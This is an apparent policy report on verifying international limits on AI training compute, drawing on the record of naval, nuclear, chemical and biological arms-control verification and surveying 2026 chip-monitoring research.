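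The draft combines its limit on total calculations with a limit on unmonitored hardware, because a small cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough. It rates one H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second. Chips in training spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic if optimistic assumption is that they achieve 50% of that rate. The largest unmonitored cluster, 16 chips, would then perform:

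16 × 990 trillion × 0.5 = 7.92 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second

At that speed the cluster would need about 15 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, and few developers would wait that long for a model that competitors could train in days.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times of about one week and two years. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used for the 990 trillion figure. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so developers using the faster format could reach the limit sooner but could not perform more operations within it.

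A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 2.3 days with 16-bit numbers. At $500,000 for 16 chips, the cluster would cost roughly $310 million, which many governments and companies could afford.

This speed matters most when the owner is a non-party. A battleship took years to build, so the parties to the 1936 treaty could spend three months consulting about a rival's new ship and still respond before it sailed. In three months, 10,000 chips could perform nearly 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 38 times the proposed ceiling. If a holdout already has the chips, other governments would have almost no time to react between its decision to train a model and the model's completion.

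Members would therefore have to keep chips away from non-parties in advance. Under the draft, they would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to any state outside the agreement, but would normally allow chip sales among themselves. This could persuade a state that depends on imports to join. It would put much less pressure on China, which already has large data centres and makes some of its own AI chips.

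The draft contains no escalator clause. If a non-party exceeded the ceiling, members would try to stop it and would not train larger models themselves. This follows from the draft's premise that superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it, so matching a rival would only add to the danger. A government that mainly fears falling behind, as Britain did when it wanted an escalator clause in 1930, would find the omission much harder to accept.

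Under an AI escalator clause, members might learn of a rival's training run only after it had finished. They would also find it hard to reverse their response, because they might never recover every copy of a model once it had spread, whereas a navy could scrap a surplus battleship.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by Scher and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the same capability needs about one twenty-seventh of the compute after three years.

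The table applies this rate to a model that needs exactly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the limit takes effect. It uses the same chip speed as the calculation above.

| Years since the limit took effect | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 16 months | 5.3 |
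| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 54 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 18 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6 days | 0.07 |

After just over four years, the model would need less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and a developer could train it without approval or monitoring. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the hardware cap from 16 chips to less than one within three years. They would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

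The threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the time it takes the required compute to halve is five to 14 months. Over three years, the faster rate would reduce the required compute almost 150-fold and the slower rate sixfold. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the required compute 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

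The MIRI paper left some margin by setting its ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which it cited as near the state of the art in August 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, that margin lasts one year. By December 2026, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce a model about as capable as one that took 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in August 2025.

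The proposal relies mainly on a ban on research that makes training much more efficient. Without that ban, the ceiling would probably have to be lowered repeatedly. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto the change in the council.

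That veto is a serious weakness because the member with the most to lose from a lower compute limit could preserve an outdated one by refusing to agree. Escalator clauses in naval treaties let a party build more even if the others objected, whereas lowering a compute limit would restrict every member, including companies partway through a training project. Drafters could avoid the veto by making the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless the members voted to stop it, but they would have to guess the pace of research in advance.

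### Objections to counting compute

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. A fixed threshold may cover a large, harmless model and miss a small one that is good at designing pathogens.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they want to prevent dangerous models from being created, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore propose limiting training compute, which developers can estimate before a run starts. The technical body could grant exemptions for large models that are probably harmless, such as those for self-driving cars or medicine.

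In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination, but advised against using compute alone to decide what precautions a model needs. Their argument supports the European threshold more clearly than it supports MIRI's ban, which applies to anything above its compute limit unless the technical body grants an exemption.

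A ceiling on training also leaves out the computation models use to answer questions or carry out tasks. Since 2024, developers have got better results by letting models work longer on each problem, so a state could improve its systems somewhat without training a larger one. Scher and colleagues mostly do not cap this computation, because controlling it would require more invasive measures. They think leaving it uncapped was tolerable with the models of August 2025, which did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. A limit on training alone would achieve less if existing models were more capable when the agreement began.

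## Verification in arms-control treaties and why states refuse it

Under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, governments relied on spies and press reports instead of inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote a 1932 memo in which the British Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. No navy could hide a whole fleet, though the Admiralty was overconfident about guns. Japan hid the true calibre of the *Yamato*'s guns until after the war.

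Governments have since tried to limit things that are much easier to hide, such as a few kilograms of plutonium or a vat of bacteria. They can't check these limits without help from the state they suspect.

### Five steps in nuclear safeguards

The NPT requires its parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The IAEA monitors those plants with cameras and with seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors visit to measure the material and take samples, and analysts assess whether the results match the declaration. If the results do not match, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether the state has broken its agreement.

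In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, on a single occasion. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors indicated that it had separated plutonium several times and so might have more than it declared. American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste stores that could have settled the question. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, but North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. In April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement.

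North Korea's false declaration concerned a plant that inspectors could visit. In Iraq, inspectors had visited declared buildings for years while the government ran a secret weapons programme in others, and they uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its basic agreement. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site.

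More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but Brazil has refused it. Brazil says it will accept no further duties until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, and it points out that those powers accept inspections only voluntarily. It also has technology to protect. In 2004 it put screens around its centrifuges, citing commercial secrets, and after months of argument the IAEA settled for a partial view.

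The Board's finding is a political decision as well as a technical one. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution, although they had read the same inspectors' report as the majority.

### Missiles under covers

The American-Soviet missile treaties had no independent inspectorate, so each side inspected the other. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two governments listed their missiles and bases, checked each other's lists on site and watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles in all. American inspectors also kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory made a permitted missile with a first stage much like that of a banned one, so the American inspectors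 used an X-ray scanner to tell them apart.

These inspection rights expired in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it relied on its own intelligence, much of which it kept secret. Russia denied the charge, and no neutral body had the power to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and they picked one missile to check. The host then opened the missile's nose section, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. Here too, each government judged the other's compliance for itself, and in January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach for refusing to let inspections resume.

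### The inspection that no party has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each party the stronger right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends the inspectors. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

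A state facing a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can then delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours, though the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving during that time. Once they are inside, the convention allows *managed access*, which means the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The United States had proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" in 1984, but by 1998 Congress had passed a law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on American soil if it might threaten national security.

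As of July 2025, no party had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). This still appears to be true at the end of 2026. In November, parties concerned about reports of chemical attacks in Sudan took the much milder step of asking its government for clarification under the same article of the convention, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026).

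A lack of suspicion cannot explain this. The United States concluded in April 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions. Yet 19 months later the head of the OPCW complained that nobody had given her staff detailed information, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the suspect cleaned up before they arrived, the accuser has helped to clear the suspect.

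Parties have preferred less confrontational methods than challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent missions to Britain, Germany, Ukraine and elsewhere under other arrangements, often at the request of the country where the suspected attack or poisoning took place. It also reports that practical arrangements for challenge inspections are incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not named the airports or other points where inspectors could enter, and 107 had given no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use.

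### The odds of catching a violation

Routine inspections avoid the need for an accusation, but inspectors may go to the wrong place. Suppose a state has 20 sites and is breaking the rules at one of them. Inspectors visit four different sites a year, picked at random, and have an 80% chance of noticing the breach if they go to the right one. Their chance of finding it within a year is:

4/20 × 0.8 = 16%

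The violator has an 84% chance of going undetected for one year and a 59% chance (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84) of going undetected for three, so the inspectors have about a 41% chance of catching it within three years. The table compares the chance of detection with and without two improvements, for violators that need different amounts of time to finish.

| Time the violator needs | Four random visits a year | Eight random visits a year | Four visits a year, after intelligence narrows the search to five sites |
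|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| 1 year | 16% | 32% | 64% |
| 3 years | 41% | 69% | 95% |
| 10 years | 83% | 98% | over 99% |

Four visits a year might deter a government planning a ten-year programme, but would hardly deter one that could finish in six months. The IAEA assumes that a state with plutonium metal could shape it into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so it aims to check such material every month. The 10,000-chip cluster described in the previous section could complete a forbidden training run in 2.3 days.

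The calculation also assumes that each visit has an independent 80% chance of detecting the violation. But a violator who fools the inspectors once may be able to fool them the same way every time, in which case the figures for longer periods are too high.

A bigger assumption is that the site in breach is on the inspectors' list. Syria declared 26 sites after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* says more than 100 others may have been involved. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions in May 2026 with a new government's help. Random visits to the 26 declared sites could never have found weapons stored elsewhere. Four visits a year spread over 126 sites would have only a 2.5% chance of finding a breach at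 one of them.

### Why an innocent state may refuse inspectors

More visits, better access and longer lists of sites all raise the odds of detecting a violation. They also show the inspecting state more of what its rival wants to hide, including things unrelated to the treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war. The first state will keep its promise if:

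δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs k each year and succeeds with probability λ. Success leaves the state better off by G than if the deal had collapsed. The left side is the deterrent. S is the total amount the deal saves the two states, and therefore the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. A cheating state loses this reward if monitors catch it, which happens with probability τ each year, or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. The factor δ, slightly below 1, reflects that next year matters less than this one.

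Invented numbers can show how this applies to the 20 sites. Suppose the whole dispute is worth 20 and conflict would leave the inspecting state with 13 and the other with 5, so a deal saves 2. A successful secret programme would be worth 13 to the state that armed, so G is 8. If λ is 10%, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, then τ must be at least 27.5%. Four random visits a year give only a 16% chance of detection, so the inspecting state would need at least seven, which give 28%.

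If visits revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always agree on enough of them. But if inspectors also learned where the air defences are weak, the inspecting state would do better in a conflict and might prefer to exploit that knowledge. In this example, no deal can hold once inspections raise the value of conflict to that state from 13 to more than about 14.3. If seven visits would reveal that much, no number of visits is both sufficient and safe.

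Coe and Vaynman test the argument on historical cases rather than with statistics. Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted to question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes and organised his bodyguard. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

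Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that a limit on armies and air forces would have needed. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried about revealing this even to a friendly country like France, which might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Objections to inspection eased during the INF negotiations. In the early 1980s the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that the proposal would let Soviet inspectors roam the most secret American factories, and concluded that they could not accept it either. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to protect themselves from embarrassment. The two sides reached a deal after limiting permanent monitoring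 to one factory each.

These cases make it hard to dismiss the trade-off, especially where private records show leaders discussing it, but they do not show how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. They calculate that the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this measures the size of the rivalries, not the share of that spending that inspections could have prevented. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks the earlier question of why adversaries agree to negotiate at all. A government that expects to win an arms race may use the risk of espionage as an excuse.

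The covers on New START's warheads and the scanner at Votkinsk both let inspectors check one fact while concealing the rest. Negotiators can also exclude the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran put reactors and centrifuge plants under close watch but gave inspectors no easy access to military bases, where Iran could have tested bomb components and where its enemies would have liked to find targets. Better satellites can remove the need for visits, as they did for the American-Soviet limits on missile silos in 1972. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying, but after the CIA's infiltration of the teams in Iraq, a suspicious government has good reason to doubt that the inspectorate would share nothing else.

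### The biological weapons protocol

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections it lacked. In March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete compromise text of about 210 pages.

States would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities, such as some vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites for up to two days, with two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. The organisation could also have investigated suspected violations and suspicious disease outbreaks.

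In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and that redrafting would not fix it. He said it would not catch cheats. The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a violator could work at an undeclared site or clean up before a visit. He also said visits would endanger biodefence secrets and American companies' confidential information. His third objection was that the protocol could weaken export controls on dangerous materials. Iran and several other states wanted to use the talks to loosen those controls.

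The European Union and many other parties considered the text imperfect but worth having. Supporters argued that a government would find it riskier to run a weapons programme behind a false declaration if outsiders might visit and ask questions, though they did not claim that a two-day visit could prove innocence. The host would control access to protect its secrets, and several countries had held trial visits at drug and biotechnology plants without losing confidential information. Critics of the American position added that US negotiators had helped to weaken the visits that Washington now called ineffective.

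The United States complained both that the visits revealed too little and that they revealed too much. Both complaints can be true if the trade-off is as severe as in the example above. That is more plausible in biology than in most fields, because a weapons laboratory can be small and looks much like a legitimate one. The United States also had secret biodefence projects to protect, which the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. In one of them, the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called the work defensive, but visitors might have asked whether the convention allowed it.

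The negotiating group worked by consensus and broke up that August without agreeing on a report. On the last day of a review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned in disarray for a year. When it resumed, the parties settled for annual discussions of narrower subjects, such as national laws and laboratory security. In 2006 they added a small support office with an initial staff of three.

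The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system. In August 2026, however, American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the group's text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia have also raised objections, and any party can block the result.

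By the end of that session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft, but none of it commits them unless they adopt the whole draft. Even then, it would only create another group to discuss verification. The current group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

In 2001, the other parties could legally have held their own conference and finished the protocol without the United States. Its absence would not have made them much less safe. In terms of the ten-state example, the United States would have been closer to a free rider than to a competitor, because the convention still banned it from making germ weapons, and visits to a Danish vaccine plant would have given it no military advantage. However, European companies might have resented visits that their American rivals escaped, and the new organisation would have lost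 its likely largest contributor.

The harder problem was who else would have joined. China, Iran and Pakistan had resisted strong inspection visits throughout the talks, and the American refusal gave them an easy reason to stay out. Most of the likely members were states that few people suspected. They could have trained inspectors and built a record of visits that did not harm business, which might have answered some American objections later, but they would have learned little about the programmes that worried them most.

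Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a similar choice that the parties face now, between a binding treaty with mandatory inspections and a flexible system that willing states could opt into. Some delegates have privately asked whether to move part of the work to another forum, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Inspectors under the Protocol could investigate a suspected attack, but its ban does not cover secret production or stockpiles.

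## Ways to verify limits on AI development

A data centre that trains frontier AI models is harder to hide than a bioweapons laboratory, because it holds thousands of chips and can use as much electricity as a town. But a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to run models for customers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, notes that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

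### From a claim to the evidence

Inspectors need a claim specific enough for evidence to disprove, such as that no training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP took place in a particular data centre last month. A government's assurance that its companies develop AI responsibly is too vague to be of much use. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, gives other examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. An operator might claim that certain chips only run finished models, or that the model it is using is the same one that passed agreed safety tests.

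Inspectors who verify a claim about one data centre still know little about the rest of the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four tasks. For a training ceiling, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared computations took place as described, that none of them exceeded the ceiling, that the known data centres ran nothing else, and that the country had no hidden data centres.

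A violator would look for the weakest of these four checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator would use a hidden one and face a 20% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues add that several small violations, each too minor to notice, might together amount to a large one.

### Where the chips are

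*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Very few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors at these plants could record each new AI chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

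For chips already in use, owners would declare what they have, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start at once if governments allowed it. A less intrusive method is for each chip to report its own location. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time the reply, which gives the maximum distance it could be from each server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips probably need better protection against this.

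Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to estimate how many chips might be missing from such a count. Epoch estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The location of chips may be unknown even when their owner is known. Epoch had searched only for large data centres, and the ones it had found held just 15% of the chips.

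Satellites could find some of the rest. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. In one study, a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

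The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study that used public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the study assumed that nobody was hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried. They also found that eight published proposals for AI agreements dealt more with monitoring known facilities than with finding hidden ones.

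### What the chips are running

An operator can prove that it did the work it declared by letting a verifier repeat part of that work. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code used between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals, runs the same steps on other computers and compares the results with the saved copies.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system for companies that pay an AI provider to train a model. The provider records a *hash* of each block of work, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The customer can then repeat any block to check it, allowing for small differences in how computers round numbers. Under a treaty, the repeated work would have to take place on computers that both governments trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

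*Compute accounting* is a way to check whether the chips did undeclared work, which repeating the declared work does not show. The verifier compares the amount of declared computation with the amount the chips could have performed. If the declared work used nearly all of their capacity, too little was left for a forbidden training run.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four parts of a claim without the others. Three are technical:

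- security features built into AI chips, which could keep a reliable log of the programs they run;
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work;
- sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters, combined with repeated computations and compute accounting.

The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, all of which rely on the large number of people who work on a frontier model. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), also recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that self-reporting by companies cannot replace outside oversight.

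Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about a simpler method, limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. Chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions mainly sends out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow only enough outside traffic for text, and they could do this without seeing any code.

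Another option in their report is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or restrict which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The table compares the six layers with four other methods from the MIRI report. Intrusiveness here means what the inspected state must let outsiders see or touch.

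| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions exist; versions that could resist a state need new designs | Potentially complete access to code and data, unless the system reports only the result | A supplier may have built in a secret way around them |
| Network taps | Designs and early pilots | Devices on the cables; confidential analysis of the traffic | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
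| Outside sensors and repeated computations | Laboratory tests and early pilots | Meters in the data centre; sensitive data on a shared secure computer | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Ready | Employees may report to a foreign body | Few employees may know, and those may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Ready | Foreign officials question engineers | Staff may lie without detection |
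| National intelligence | In use | Needs no consent | Other states may not believe or be allowed to see the evidence |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Ready if states grant access | Inspectors enter data centres | Shows where chips are but not what they run |
| Remote location checks | Need better chip security | Can reveal only an approximate location | A stolen key allows a false location |
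| Limits on data traffic | Need minor changes to existing equipment | Physical access but no access to code | Better ways of training across separate sites may need less traffic |
| Secure testing of a model | Limited versions exist | Neither side sees the other's model or test questions | Chips may not resist a state's attacks, and the tests themselves are immature |

When none of these methods can determine what a group of chips is doing, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors turn the chips off and make sure they stay off. The operator would lose any legitimate work those chips could have done, which gives it a reason to help develop better verification methods.

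### Tests and prototypes from 2026

Researchers tested several of the technical methods in 2026, mostly on a small scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip ran a finished model or sat idle, and used these recordings to build a detector that raises an alarm when the current departs from the usual patterns. He gave the detector no examples of training. On a later test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training he had mixed with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

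At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips. Even so, they would need far fewer false alarms before they could treat an alarm as grounds for an accusation.

The detector also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, which would alert inspectors to the problem. When the recording included training, the detector could miss hidden training and give no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording as well as the later monitoring. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

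Other researchers have used examples to teach detectors to recognise training. The detector in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) was 97% accurate, and Rahman and Tajdari's (2026) was 98% accurate, according to Kimpson. Both did worse against some unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught only 43% of one kind. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught between 48% and 88% of another, although a second test raised this to at least 98%.

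These detectors identify what kind of work a chip is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much work an electricity meter could miss. Measurements from Nvidia A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to define capacity. It fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also repeat the declared work and the strictest restrictions considered in the paper applied.

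If the 5.9% figure held for a large facility with 10,000 H100 chips, the unexplained capacity would be enough for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 20 days. Meters could therefore verify compliance with a ceiling well above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP more easily than with MIRI's.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the data. The verifier could later choose some hashes at random. The operator would then have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computations and check whether they followed the rules.

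If a share p of the operator's records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If 0.1% of a data centre's records are false, a verifier who checks 3,200 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.01% were false, the verifier would need about 32,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

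The device is meant for governments that would not trust a processor supplied by the other side. Simple optical splitters would copy the light in the cables, so each side could check the traffic with its own equipment. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but by June 2026 they had published only a design. The device would do little against an operator who trained a forbidden model and kept it inside the building, because it detects the results of undeclared work only when they leave.

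Two pilot projects are closer to working equipment. Amodo is building a system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted verification devices to H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes the project more informative than a company's own demonstration. The article describing both projects is the firms' own account and reports no results.

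### Chips outside the agreement

A high percentage of monitored chips can be falsely reassuring, because what a violator can build depends on the absolute number left unmonitored. If inspectors monitored 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, about 20,000 would remain, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in little more than a day.

The next table shows how long different numbers of unmonitored chips would take to reach three compute ceilings. The times assume that every chip is an H100 running at half its rated speed, as in the calculations on numerical limits above. All three ceilings appear in proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

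| Unmonitored chips | Share of 20.2 million | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005% | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |

To enforce a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, inspectors would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, far too small for satellites to detect. With a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup>, they could focus on clusters of around 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. The higher ceiling is much easier to verify, but it permits more capable models and would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

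An agreement has a large gap if a state that owns many chips stays outside it. If China refused to join and every other chip were monitored, the agreement would cover 94% of the chips in Epoch's count. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China, if they could all work together, could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about three weeks. Other governments would probably know about China's biggest data centres from satellites and spies, but they would have no inspectors or meters inside to show what the chips were running.

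A state that makes chips would cause a different problem if it stayed outside the agreement. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, members must search for hidden chips mainly at the start, because they track every new one afterwards. The outside state's factories would add untracked chips every year. Members could estimate the output from the size of the factories and their purchases of machinery, but they could not trace each chip to a building.

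Missing records also make members harder to check. Suppose the accounts showed 50,000 more chips made than registered. If every chip owner and maker had joined the agreement, a member must have lost or hidden them. But if a large state had not joined, any member could claim that smugglers had probably taken the chips there, which would be hard to disprove.

### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in September 2026 that nobody could verify whether China honoured any commitment on AI, whereas Soviet commitments on nuclear weapons could be verified. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He opposed a slowdown in the most advanced AI and said China had already rejected one.

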